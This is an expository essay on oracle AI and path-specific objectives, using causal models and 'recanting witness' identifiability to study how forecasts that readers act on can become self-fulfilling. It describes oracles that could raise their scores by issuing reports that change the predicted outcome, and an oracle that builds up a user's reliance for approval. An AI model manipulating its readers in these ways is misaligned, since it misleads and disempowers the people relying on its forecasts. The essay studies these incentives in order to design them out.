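# Recanting witnesses in oracle AI: when the people who use a forecast also change what it predicts

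## Oracles, their readers and path-specific objectives

In work on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is an answer or a forecast. The design appeals to researchers because it seems to limit a capable system's influence, since an answer changes nothing until a person reads it and acts on it. But a forecast is of little use unless someone acts on it, and acting on it can change the event it predicts.

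An imaginary hospital receives a forecast every Friday of whether the next week's admissions will be "high" or "normal". A manager who reads "high" opens a reserve ward. The open ward shortens the wait for a bed, which is why the hospital pays for forecasts. It also raises admissions, because doctors with spare beds admit borderline patients they would otherwise send home. To keep the arithmetic easy, we assume that admissions are always high when the ward is open, and that when it is shut they are high only in a week of bad illness. In this example, the report is the forecast as the manager receives it, the reader is the manager, the outcome is admissions, and the score is the number that the oracle's training pushes up.

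Suppose a correct report scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the evidence one Friday puts the chance of a bad week at 20 per cent. Reporting "normal" then scores 0.8 on average. Reporting "high" scores 1 whatever the evidence, because the ward opens in response and fills. Enough training on this score would produce an oracle that reports "high" every week and is always correct, but whose reports carry no information.

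One remedy is to score the oracle only on effects that occur through causal paths the designer approves of. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a general version of this idea for AI agents in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Their version relies on some causal terms, which the hospital example can illustrate.

### The reader's place in the graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. In the hospital, the report ($R$) affects the manager's belief about the coming week ($B$), which affects whether she opens the ward ($A$). Her action affects both her benefit, the shorter waits ($V$), and the outcome, the admissions ($Y$). The week's level of illness ($L$) also affects the benefit and the outcome, and it affects the report through the oracle's evidence, but the report does not affect it. The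 score depends directly on the outcome and the report, because a score for accuracy has to compare the two, and also on the benefit if the designer wants to reward usefulness.

A mediator is a variable that lies between a cause and its effect. The report affects the hospital only through two mediators, the manager's belief and the manager's action. Two routes run from the report through belief and action, and they separate only after the manager has acted. The use route leads to benefit, where the report helps the manager as intended. The influence route leads to admissions, where the report changes what it predicts in a way the designer does not want to reward.

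A graph shows which variables affect which others, and a structural causal model also specifies how. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) takes its definition from Judea Pearl. Each variable has a function that determines its value from its parents in the graph and its own random term, and the random terms are independent of one another. For example, the manager's action is $A = f_A(B, u_A)$, where $u_A$ stands for everything about her that the graph leaves out, such as how cautious she feels that morning. Once every random term has a value, the functions determine the value of every variable.

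*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) sets out a hierarchy of three kinds of question that such a model can answer. An associational question is how often admissions are high in weeks with a "high" report. Illness affects both the report and admissions, so the answer combines the report's effect on admissions with the oracle's skill at predicting them. An interventional question is how often admissions would be high if somebody sent "high" regardless of the evidence. The answer comes from replacing the report's function with a constant and leaving every other function unchanged. A counterfactual question is about one particular week, such as whether the manager, who read "high" and opened the ward, would have opened it after a routine bulletin. The answer comes from keeping the random terms at the values implied by that week's events, changing the report, and running the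 functions again. $A(r)$ and $Y(r)$ denote the action and the outcome under a report $r$.

Counterfactuals can also be nested. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a website that shows posts to a user, affecting both her opinions and her clicks. One can ask how likely she would be to click on the post she sees if she held the opinions she would have formed after seeing a different one. The different post then affects the click only through her opinions.

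### Effects along chosen paths

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, used such nested counterfactuals to isolate the part of an effect that travels along particular paths. One of his examples is a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug helps her only in combination with aspirin. If a researcher gives everybody a fixed dose of aspirin, the drug works on this patient, and Pearl calls this a controlled direct effect. If the patient instead takes the amount of aspirin she would have taken without the drug, which is none, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. Robins and Greenland had already defined the natural version in 1992 as the "pure direct effect", as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts. The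 natural version matters more for oracles because its baseline is what readers would have done anyway, not a setting that somebody imposes on them.

Pearl's paper describes a firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor, which needs to know what effect the decision would have if the competitor did not react. An oracle's designer who wants to score a forecast as though its reader had not reacted needs the same kind of quantity.

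Pearl gives a general method for longer routes. The analyst picks the edges to keep and compares a new value of the cause with a reference value. Each function in the model receives its inputs' current values along the kept edges and, along all other edges, the values those inputs would have had under the reference. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the new value in this altered model. In Pearl's example, $X$ acts on $Z$ and $W$, $Z$ acts on $W$ and $Y$, and $W$ acts on $Y$. To isolate the route $X \to Z \to W \to Y$, he gives $Z$ the new value $x$, gives $W$ the new $Z$ but the reference value $x^*$, and gives $Y$ the new $W$ but the reference value of $Z$.

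In the hospital the reference is a default report $r_0$, a routine bulletin with no forecast in it, after which the manager leaves the ward shut. Cutting the edge from action to outcome and keeping the others gives, for a report $r$,

$$B=f_B(r,u_B),\quad A=f_A(B,u_A),\quad V=f_V(A,L,u_V),\quad Y=f_Y(A(r_0),L,u_Y).$$

Belief, action and benefit depend on the real report, while admissions take the value they would have had after the bulletin. Accuracy is measured against that value, so on the Friday with a 20 per cent chance of a bad week, "high" scores 0.2 and "normal" scores 0.8. The oracle can no longer raise its score by filling the ward, and it does best by reporting "high" only when the evidence makes a bad week more likely than not.

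### The 2022 proposal

Farquhar and colleagues call part of an agent's environment delicate when it is both subtle, meaning that a reward for it is hard to specify, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. One example is a person's political beliefs. Nobody has an uncontroversial ranking of beliefs to write into a reward, and using one might be unethical even if it existed. Another example is the market price of an asset, which is an obvious thing to ask an oracle about. A designer could easily specify a reward for the price, but deliberately influencing it may be illegal market manipulation. Their approach gives the delicate part no reward of its own and removes the agent's incentive to control it.

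That reason has a formal counterpart, the instrumental control incentive, which Everitt and colleagues had defined in 2021. Let an agent follow an optimal policy $\pi^*$, and let one variable $X$ alone take the value that some decision $d$ would have given it. If this changes the expected utility $U$ for every optimal policy, given what the agent observes ($o$), the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$:

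$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid o]\neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid o].$$

Such an incentive can arise exactly when the graph contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. The absence of a path rules the incentive out, while a path shows that some model with this graph has the incentive, but not how strong it is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats the related notion of intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy. An agent can also intend an outcome only if such a path passes through that outcome.

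Under the plain accuracy score, a path runs from the report through admissions to the score, so the graph allows an incentive to control admissions. After the cut, no path leads from the report to admissions, so that incentive is gone. If the score also rewards benefit, incentives to control the manager's belief and action can remain, because both still lie on the use route. Farquhar and colleagues do not discuss the hospital case, but Carey lists self-fulfilling predictions, a worry he credits to Armstrong and O'Rourke, among the problems that objectives of this kind address.

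The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues gives an action the utility that would follow if the delicate variables took the values they would have had under a default action. It extends a 2016 suggestion by Taylor that an agent could optimise a quantity while ignoring its effects through some channel. Designers have to pick the default and then estimate what the delicate state would have done under it. The most principled way is to simulate a trusted default policy. Cheaper substitutes are a rule for how the delicate state usually drifts, or simply freezing it at its current value. Whichever they use, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action even indirectly, or the incentive comes back. (Experiments cannot in general determine the objective's value once effects run over several steps, as the paper concedes, so it relies on simulation or on further assumptions.)

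In their simplest demonstration, an agent is trying to reach a melting ice cream. The long path always gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but only when it is clear, and a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but opens the short path. An ordinary reward maximiser does this and collects 10. The path-specific objective treats the person's position as the delicate state and fixes it at "on the path", so the short path is worth 0 even after the push. The agent therefore takes the long path and collects 1. This lower reward is the desired result, because the reward function leaves out something people care about.

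Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent fallible, with a 10 per cent chance of a random action at each step. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident, then took the short path because the calculation restarts from the person's current position. Its average reward was 1.43. On a corrected reward that deducts 11 for barging, the fallible agent scored 0.9, the reliable one 1 and the ordinary maximiser −1. Farquhar and colleagues admit that a designer could have included that penalty from the start in a world this small. The example demonstrates the mechanism but is no evidence that it works at scale.

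### Removing an incentive and removing an influence

Cutting an edge changes how the oracle is scored, but not how its report affects the hospital. Suppose the chance of a bad week is 70 per cent. The oracle, under the path-specific score for accuracy, reports "high", the manager opens the ward, and admissions are certain to be high. After a bulletin, they would have been high with probability 0.7. The report still raises the probability of high admissions by 30 percentage points, but the oracle gets no credit for that increase in its score.

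In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues compare this with impact measures, which penalise an agent for moving some variable away from a baseline. They write that impact measures "try not to influence", while path-specific objectives "don't try to influence". The penalty gives the agent an incentive to hold the variable in place, so a recommender penalised for changes in its users' tastes may keep them from developing new interests. Similarly, a penalty on changes in admissions would favour reports that lead the manager to do nothing, even in weeks when she ought to open the ward.

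Carey's formal term for the leftover influence is the impact incentive, which covers effects that optimal behaviour brings about whether or not they help to earn utility. Its graphical test is looser than the one for control. The variable and some utility node must both lie downstream of the decision, but no path from the decision to utility has to run through the variable. Admissions still meet that condition after the cut, because they remain downstream of the report in the real hospital.

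Whether such side effects do harm depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A variable is stable if it is robust to actions that are not aimed at it. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed the right way in the right spots but withstands being used as a mallet. Their second experiment simulated an unstable case, a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them. Over 100 runs, the path-specific versions slowed the drift in preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, but they did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

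Stability is a demanding requirement for an oracle's readers. A report that changed neither their beliefs nor their actions would have no use route. A useful oracle therefore has to change what its readers believe or do, and the designer must hope that the outcome is robust to that change.

Readers also change with experience, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that shift over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an oracle whose advice a person at first ignores. Left alone, the person chooses a hard, valued task over an easy alternative in every round. A reliant user gives the same answer more approval, so the oracle's objective can reward building up reliance, even at some sacrifice. Each message is admissible on its own, but reliance still climbs to a level that depends on how much weight the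 objective gives to the future. It reaches one third with a discount factor of 0.6, eight ninths with 0.9, and about 0.99 with 0.99. The approval bonus is an assumption of the model, and without it the objective does not reward building reliance. If the assumption holds, an inspection on the first day is falsely reassuring because the arrow from report to belief is still weak.

Shortening the horizon removes the motive to influence a reader for the sake of later rounds. *MONA* (2025) presents a training method that optimises each step separately with the help of an overseer's approval, and uses the graphical test to prove the corresponding point for agents in general. Under this method, an action has control incentives over the current state and that step's rewards but not over later states, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning allows incentives over all of them.

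Shortening the horizon does not remove a difficulty that is already present in the hospital's equations for a single week. Benefit depends on the action the manager takes after the real report, while admissions depend on the action she would have taken after the bulletin. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes such quantities as two hypothetical interventions on the same cause, one for each set of paths, which may be incompatible. If "high" would make the manager open the ward and the bulletin would not, the ward has to be open in the calculation of waiting times and shut in the calculation of admissions. A variable that has to take two conflicting values in this way, as her action does here, is called a recanting witness.

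## When a reader becomes a recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, introduced the term "recanting witness" and worked out when such a variable stops experiments from determining a path-specific effect. Their criterion depends only on the graph, so a designer can check a proposed score before collecting any data. Nobody seems to have applied the criterion by name to an oracle's readers, so the applications below are inferences from it.

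### The criterion and the edge rule

Let $G$ be the full causal graph, and let $g$ be the part that remains after the analyst cuts some edges. A variable $W$, other than the cause, is a recanting witness if $g$ contains a directed path from the cause to $W$ and another from $W$ to the effect, and $G$ also contains a directed path from $W$ to the effect that includes at least one cut edge.

If the graph contains a witness, even the results of every possible experiment on its variables would not be enough to determine the path-specific effect. If it contains none, experiments do determine the effect, provided that no two variables share a hidden cause. A model that meets this condition is Markovian, which means that each random term enters the function of only one variable. The hospital model has this property by assumption, but a real hospital may not. The negative half of the result does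 not need the assumption, because hidden causes can only make an effect harder to determine. (The vocabulary varies. Avin and colleagues say that a graph "satisfies" the criterion when it has a witness, while in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* the criterion is the requirement that there be none.)

The name compares the variable to a witness who changes her story. Avin and colleagues write that the variable in some sense "tries to have it both ways".

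Their example concerns AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and everything except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. To model this, she cuts the edge from antibiotics to survival. She then needs both the value pneumonia has under AZT, because pneumonia itself affects survival, and the value it would have had without AZT, because that value determines the antibiotics. Experiments cannot answer this question. They can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so she needs only the value headaches would have had without AZT.

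The painkiller question is easier because the cut can move upstream. When a researcher cuts every edge out of a variable, she can cut the edges into it instead and get the same effect. The cut between painkillers and survival can therefore move to the edge from headaches to painkillers, and then to the edge from AZT to headaches. The cut between antibiotics and survival can't move past pneumonia, because pneumonia has another outgoing edge that the researcher wants to keep. Avin and colleagues proved that when there is no recanting witness, all the cuts can move to edges that leave the cause.

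This leads to an equivalent rule, edge consistency, under which each edge out of the cause may carry only one value. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) uses the term edge intervention for an assignment of values to edges. An ordinary experiment is the special case where every edge out of the cause carries the same value. When there are no hidden common causes, data always determine the result of an edge intervention, as *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) notes, but a recanting witness can still prevent them from determining a path-specific effect.

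For an oracle, the cause is the report and the effect is the score $S$. Kept edges out of the report carry the actual report $r$, and cut edges carry the default $r_0$. If $r_X$ is the value on the edge from the report to a variable $X$, the score has the distribution

$$P(S=s)=\sum\ \prod_{X\neq R}P\big(x\mid r_X,\ \text{other parents of }X\big),$$

where the sum covers all values of the variables other than the report and the score. A variable with no edge from the report simply has no $r_X$. Each factor describes how one variable responds to one report, so an experiment that sends that report can supply it.

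A recanting witness also prevents experiments from determining Farquhar and colleagues' objective over several steps. The witness is the part of the environment that is not delicate, which affects the reward along a kept edge and the later delicate state along a cut one. Acting in a single step avoids a witness only if the agent's action reaches the delicate state and the rest of the environment along separate edges. An oracle that issues one forecast acts in a single step but does not meet this condition, because its report reaches the whole hospital along one edge, the one into the manager's belief.

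### Scoring accuracy alone

Suppose the score is a function $s(r,y)$ of the report and the outcome, and the designer cuts every path through the reader. The report has two outgoing edges. The edge to the score carries $r$, because the score has to assess the forecast that the oracle actually gave. The edge to the manager's belief carries $r_0$. Every path from her belief to the score contains a cut edge, so neither her belief nor her action is a witness. On a Friday with evidence $e$, the average score is

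$$\mathbb{E}[S\mid e]=\sum_y s(r,y)\,P\big(Y(r_0)=y\mid e\big).$$

The designer wrote $s$, so the only unknown is the probability of each outcome after a bulletin. The hospital can estimate these probabilities by sending bulletins in randomly chosen weeks.

This is an ordinary scoring rule averaged over outcomes under the default report, so it has the usual properties of such rules. For example, suppose the oracle reports a probability $p$ of high admissions and receives a score of $1-(y-p)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for high admissions and 0 for normal ones. If the chance of high admissions after a bulletin is 20 per cent, reporting 0.2 scores 0.84 on average and reporting 1 scores 0.2. The oracle does best by reporting the true probability.

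Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, credit Armstrong with the original proposal for a counterfactual oracle, in which the operators sometimes hide a prediction until the question has resolved and train only on those cases. Silence is then the default report. Armstrong also gave a formula for "factoring out certain routes", meant for AI systems that act as well as for oracles. The designer lists the variables on the banned routes, gives them the distribution they would have under a default action, and lets everything else respond to the real action. With the manager's belief as the banned variable, the oracle should choose the report $r$ that maximises

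$$\sum_b P(B=b\mid r_0,e)\;\mathbb{E}[S\mid B=b,\,R=r,\,e].$$

In the oracle's case the report affects the outcome only through people who read it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which studies competing forecasters, likewise treats the reader's reaction as the causal pathway by which a prediction affects outcomes. Once the belief and the evidence are known, then, the report gives no further information about admissions, and the formula becomes

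$$\sum_b P(b\mid r_0,e)\sum_y P(y\mid b,e)\,s(r,y)=\sum_y s(r,y)\,P(y\mid r_0,e).$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy score above, so Armstrong's formula is the same objective, reached through the reader's belief. Statisticians call its general form the mediation formula, with the banned variable as the mediator.

Estimating the score through the manager's belief requires extra assumptions. Armstrong assumes that any value the banned variable can take under the default is also possible under every other action. Otherwise, there would be no data for estimating the second factor. A manager who always believes a "high" report would violate this condition. Hidden common causes of her belief and admissions are another problem. Suppose an unrecorded rumour of an outbreak makes the manager readier to believe "high" and also brings more patients to the hospital. If she stays calm after reading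 "high", there was probably no rumour, so her belief and the report together predict admissions better than her belief alone. Averaging the score directly over randomly chosen bulletin weeks avoids both problems because it doesn't use her belief.

### Adding a reward for benefit

A designer who wants useful forecasts may also reward the shorter waits. The path from report to belief to action to benefit then has to stay, while the edge from action to admissions remains cut. That cut cannot move upstream, because the designer wants to keep the edge from the manager's action to the benefit. Her belief is therefore a recanting witness. Her action is one too under the definition of Avin and colleagues, but *Graphical models for mediation analysis* uses the term only for a variable directly after the cause, which here is the belief. Under either definition, the edge from report to belief would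 have to carry both $r$ and $r_0$.

The average score now depends on a pair of actions:

$$\mathbb{E}[S\mid e]=\sum_{a,a'}P\big(A(r)=a,\ A(r_0)=a'\mid e\big)\;q(r,a,a',e).$$

Here $q$ is the average score when waits respond to action $a$ and admissions respond to action $a'$ in the same week. Experiments can estimate $q$ if the hospital records the level of illness. In general, they cannot estimate the other factor, the probability that the same manager on the same Friday would take action $a$ after the real report and $a'$ after the bulletin. That probability is a cross-world quantity, meaning it depends on what one person would do under two incompatible conditions.

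Armstrong's formula does not avoid this problem. If the banned variable is the manager's belief, both waits and admissions take their default values, and the oracle gets no credit for being useful. If the banned variable is admissions, the formula requires the average wait during weeks when the report was "high" and admissions were normal. The hospital has no such weeks, because the manager always opens the ward after a "high" report and an open ward always fills. Even in a hospital that had such weeks, the formula would give the wrong answer in general, because the manager's action depends on the report and affects both waits and admissions.

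The score can still be calculated in some models whose graph has a witness. In the hospital as first described, the manager always opens the ward after "high" and never after a bulletin, so only one pair of actions is possible and the missing probability is known. The difficulty arises when her response to each message varies from one Friday to another for reasons nobody can observe.

A score that is the sum of accuracy and benefit is another exception. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the hospital could measure benefit in weeks with real reports and accuracy in weeks with bulletins, without needing the pair of actions. Avin and colleagues mention that in linear models the effect can be found despite a witness, and an additive score works for a similar reason.

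But an additive score can bring back the original problem. Suppose an open ward adds $v$ to the score. On the Friday with a 20 per cent chance of a bad week, "high" scores $0.2+v$ on average and "normal" scores 0.8, so the oracle reports "high" if $v$ is more than 0.6. If $v$ is more than 1, it reports "high" every week whatever the evidence, and its reports again carry no information. The designer could instead add $v$ only when the forecast is correct. "High" would then score $0.2(1+v)$, and for any $v$, "normal" would score more when the chance of a bad week was low enough. However, this score multiplies a benefit that depends on the manager's real action by an accuracy that depends on her default action. To calculate its average, the hospital needs the joint probability that experiments cannot provide.

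### Forecasts of the reader's own action

Suppose the manager asks whether the reserve ward will be open next week, perhaps because she has to book nurses. The outcome is now her own action. The forecast can help her only by changing what she decides, which also affects whether the forecast is correct.

Cutting the edge into her belief would remove the influence, but also any credit the oracle gets for helping her decide. Keeping the edge would let the oracle earn points by persuading her, since a forecast of "open" that makes her open the ward is correct. In the admissions case, the designer could at least cut an edge between the manager's action and a separate event. Here there is no separate event, and the only edges left to cut are inside the score. A designer could reward the benefit of her real decision but check the forecast against the decision she would have made after a bulletin.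 Her action would then be a recanting witness again, and a forecast of "shut" could count as correct in a week when she read it, changed her mind and opened the ward.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, makes a related objection to forecasts that assume nobody will read them. A person who has read the forecast knows that this assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what she comes to believe, Heitzig argues, the forecast "describes the wrong world". The objection is strongest when the forecast concerns her own decision, because she alone then determines how the actual world differs from the one the forecast assumes. It is weaker for someone who wants to know what would happen if she did nothing.

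Readers can also produce the outcome together, even when no single reader decides it. Rubi and Johannes point to prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a research or romantic partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one makes people suspect a hidden flaw, so either can affect whether potential partners get in touch. They also discuss a highly trusted oracle that forecasts share prices. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, which moves the price in the predicted direction. Because the outcome in these cases consists largely of what readers do, the designer has the same difficulty as with the manager's question about her own ward.

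### Rivers, banks, founders and patients

Most readers of a forecast of a river's height next week have no influence route to that height. They move their cars and put sandbags at their doors, and the river rises just as far. If these are the only readers, a designer can score accuracy and also reward benefit without cutting any influence route. But if an engineer who runs a dam upstream reads the forecast and releases water early, she changes the height that the oracle predicted. Classifying a question therefore requires knowing who will read the answer and what they can do about it.

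Forecasts of flood deaths are harder because people want them in order to prevent the deaths. If the oracle forecasts 50 deaths and the town evacuates in time, the forecast is wrong because the warning worked. A score for accuracy alone still has no recanting witness. It compares the forecast with the deaths that would have occurred without a warning, which is probably what the emergency services want to know. If the score also rewards a low death toll, the decision to evacuate and the death toll both become recanting witnesses. The death toll needs its real value for one part of the score and its default value for the other.

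When depositors read that their bank is likely to fail, they may withdraw their money. This protects their savings (the use route) but also drains the bank (the influence route). A score that rewards both accuracy and protected savings therefore makes the withdrawal a recanting witness. An additive score does not help much, because the benefit depends on the outcome. Withdrawing early protects a depositor only if the bank goes on to fail. A designer who does not want to reward the oracle for causing a run has to work out how much the real withdrawals would have saved had the bank failed or survived as it would have after the default report. The answer depends on which depositors would have withdrawn in both cases.

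Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money comes in. Heitzig sets out to solve the problem that more than one answer might come true once announced. If the founder wants the forecast in order to decide how much effort to put in, her question is close to the manager's question about her own ward, because the founder's effort is a large part of what makes the company succeed.

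A designer might accept that the founder will work harder after a good forecast, and object only to the money the forecast attracts. The report then has separate edges to the founder and to the investors, and cutting the edge to the investors creates no witness as long as the founder and the investors share no hidden cause. They probably do share one. For example, industry news that nobody recorded could make all of them more responsive to a forecast. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* covers such cases with the idea of a recanting district, a group of variables linked by hidden common causes. If one variable in the district has to respond to the real report and another to the default, experiments cannot determine the score, even though no single variable has to take two values.

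van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) analysed the clinical case in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, which studies models that predict a patient's outcome and then guide treatment. In their main example, which is hypothetical, a medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, and decides to reserve it for those with the longest expected survival. A model trained on the centre's past records predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. It predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get the therapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it would have helped, and they die even sooner, which fits the model's prediction.

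Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without therapy, while 40 per cent of those with fast-growing tumours survive with therapy and 20 per cent without. After the change, 20 more patients in every 100 with fast-growing tumours die within six months. A common measure of a model's discrimination is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. If the two groups are equal in size, this measure rises from about 0.65 to about 0.75, so the model would appear to have improved in a routine check.

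van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this can happen under fairly simple conditions. They assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that they now treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above some threshold. If treatment never lowers the chance of that outcome in either group, discrimination after deployment stays the same or improves, however good or bad the model was to begin with. When the outcome is a good one, such as survival, the model does harm if it leads doctors to stop treating a group that was benefiting. It does good if doctors previously treated nobody and the newly treated group benefits, and discrimination rises in that case too. The measure can also fall because a model is working well, for example when doctors start giving an effective preventive drug to high-risk patients. In the simulations, harmful models appeared at ordinary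 sizes of treatment effect, and some raised the measure by more than 0.1. The evidence consists of a theorem and simulations, without data on real patients, but the practice behind the example is real. Doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer specifically to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook.

The treatment decision lies on the use route, where it spares patients side effects, and on the influence route, where it changes how long they live. A score that rewards both accuracy and fewer side effects would therefore make it a recanting witness. A score for accuracy alone would not, but it would not have protected these patients either. The centre trained its model on records from before deployment, so the model already predicted survival under the old treatment policy, which is what the accuracy-only score rewards when that policy is the default. Training did not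 reward the model for the deaths. The harm occurred because doctors took a low chance of survival under treatment as a reason to withhold it.

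## Why experiments cannot determine the objective's value

When a score has a recanting witness, its average depends on what the same reader would do after each of two different reports on the same occasion, but an experiment can send her only one. A hypothetical example about a bank shows how much the average can depend on this missing information.

### A depositor who can sink her bank

In this example, there are many banks, each with one depositor whose withdrawal can make it fail. Every week she receives either a routine bulletin, which is the default report, or a warning that the bank is in trouble. The bulletin alarms 30 per cent of these depositors and the warning alarms 80 per cent. Alarmed depositors withdraw and the others stay. A bank fails with probability 0.6 after a withdrawal and 0.2 otherwise, and no hidden cause affects both the depositor and the bank. The score is 10 if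 she withdraws from a bank that fails, −2 if she withdraws from one that survives, and 0 if she stays.

If the designer cuts nothing, a withdrawal is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times2=5.2$ on average. The warning therefore scores $0.8\times5.2=4.16$ and the bulletin $0.3\times5.2=1.56$. Much of the warning's lead comes from failures it causes. It raises the chance of failure from 32 to 52 per cent, and the oracle then earns points because depositors escaped in time.

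Now suppose the designer cuts the edge from withdrawal to failure. The depositor responds to the warning, but the bank responds to whatever she would have done after the bulletin. Let $s$ be the share of depositors whom both reports would alarm. Their banks fail with probability 0.6, so their withdrawals are still worth 5.2 each. Another $0.8-s$ withdraw after the warning but would have stayed after the bulletin. Their banks fail with probability 0.2, so their withdrawals are worth only $0.2\times10-0.8\times2=0.4$ each. Everyone else stays and scores 0. The warning's score is

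$$5.2s+0.4(0.8-s)=0.32+4.8s.$$

The bulletin still scores 1.56. It is its own default, so the actual withdrawal and the default withdrawal are the same.

Experiments supply the 30 per cent and the 80 per cent, but these figures do not determine $s$. It is at most 0.3, because the bulletin alarms only 30 per cent of depositors. The two percentages add up to 110, so at least 10 per cent of depositors must be in both groups, and $s$ is at least 0.1. The warning's score therefore lies between 0.80 and 1.76, a range that includes the bulletin's 1.56.

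Either of two assumptions would determine $s$. If responses are independent, a depositor whom the bulletin would alarm is no more or less likely than any other to be alarmed by the warning, so $s=0.3\times0.8=0.24$. If responses are monotone, the warning would alarm everyone whom the bulletin would alarm, so $s=0.3$.

| | Smallest overlap | Independent responses | Monotone responses |
|---|---|---|---|
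| Both reports alarm her ($s$) | 10% | 24% | 30% |
| Only the warning alarms her | 70% | 56% | 50% |
| Only the bulletin alarms her | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| Neither alarms her | 0% | 14% | 20% |
| Warning's score | 0.80 | 1.472 | 1.76 |
| Bulletin's score | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Better report | Bulletin | Bulletin | Warning |

The choice depends on how many depositors would be alarmed only by the bulletin. A depositor who has heard rumours, for example, might take a bland bulletin for a cover-up and a frank warning for a sign that somebody is dealing with the problem. Sending the warning gains 0.4 for each depositor whom only the warning alarms and loses 5.2 for each one whom only the bulletin alarms. If responses are independent, the gain is $0.56\times0.4=0.224$ and the loss is $0.06\times5.2=0.312$, so the bulletin is the better choice. The two reports tie when $s$ is about 0.258. The designer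 should prefer the warning only if the bulletin alone would alarm fewer than about 4.2 per cent of depositors, and an experiment that sends each depositor one report cannot measure that share.

### Sending the same depositor both reports

The designer cannot find $s$ by sending each depositor the bulletin one week and the warning another, because $s$ describes what a depositor would do in a single week, with her mood and everything else about that week held fixed. Suppose her alarm depends partly on a mood that changes at random from week to week. Then 30 per cent of depositors withdraw in the bulletin week, 80 per cent of those also withdraw in the warning week, and the experiment gives 24 per cent whatever the true value of $s$. If responses within each week were monotone, the designer would conclude that $s$ is 0.24 and choose the wrong report.

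The experiment would work if the depositor's response depended only on a fixed temperament and the first report had no lasting effect on her. The designer can partly check for a fixed temperament by sending the bulletin twice. If temperaments are fixed, the same 30 per cent of depositors withdraw both times, whereas if moods vary independently from week to week, only 9 per cent do. However, the same 30 per cent would also withdraw both times if depositors repeated their first decision out of habit.

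The first report is also likely to affect how depositors respond to the second. Someone who read a warning last week will read this week's bulletin differently, and someone who has already withdrawn all her money cannot withdraw it again. Reversing the order of the reports for half the depositors would show the average effect of the order, but not what any one depositor would have done without the earlier report. Asking her would not help much, because her answer would be only a forecast about herself.

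A larger experiment does not help either. Avin and colleagues call an effect experimentally identifiable if controlled experiments allow a consistent estimate of it, one that approaches the true value as the data grow. More depositors would make the 30 and 80 per cent figures more precise, but $s$ could still be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3.

Knowing more about each depositor can narrow the range of possible values for $s$. Suppose half of them read the financial press. The warning alarms all of these readers and the bulletin alarms 60 per cent of them, while in the other half the warning alarms 60 per cent and the bulletin nobody. The overall percentages are still 80 and 30, but the depositors whom both reports would alarm now make up exactly 60 per cent of the first half and none of the second, so $s$ must be 0.3. The designer has measured part of what was previously hidden in the depositor's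 random term. The example gives an exact value because in each half one of the reports has the same effect on everybody, which is unusual. If each report alarms only some members of a group, the overlap within that group again has a range of possible values.

Such measurements can also refute the assumption of monotone responses. If the bulletin alarms more people in any group than the warning does, some people in that group must react in the contrary way. Finding no such group doesn't confirm the assumption, because a group that mostly reacts as expected can still include a few contrary depositors.

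### Two predictors that no data can tell apart

The gap in the data also limits what training can achieve. Suppose two predictors model the depositor. The first draws one random number between 0 and 1 for her each week, and predicts that the bulletin alarms her if the number is below 0.3 and the warning alarms her if it is below 0.8. Whenever the bulletin would alarm her, the warning would too, so $s=0.3$. The second draws two independent numbers, and compares one with 0.3 for the bulletin and the other with 0.8 for the warning, so $s=0.3\times0.8=0.24$.

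Both predictors give the right probability of withdrawal after each report and of failure after each decision, so they assign the same probability to every possible result of every experiment on the reports, withdrawals and failures. Yet an oracle that maximises the path-specific score will send the warning if it uses the first predictor and the bulletin if it uses the second.

Training for accuracy changes a predictor when its forecasts fit the data badly. These two predictors always fit equally well, so training does not favor either one. A Bayesian predictor starts with a probability distribution over possible values of $s$ and updates it on evidence, but once it has the two percentages, further data do not change that distribution. The choice of report then depends on the predictor's starting assumptions or on some accident of how the designer built it.

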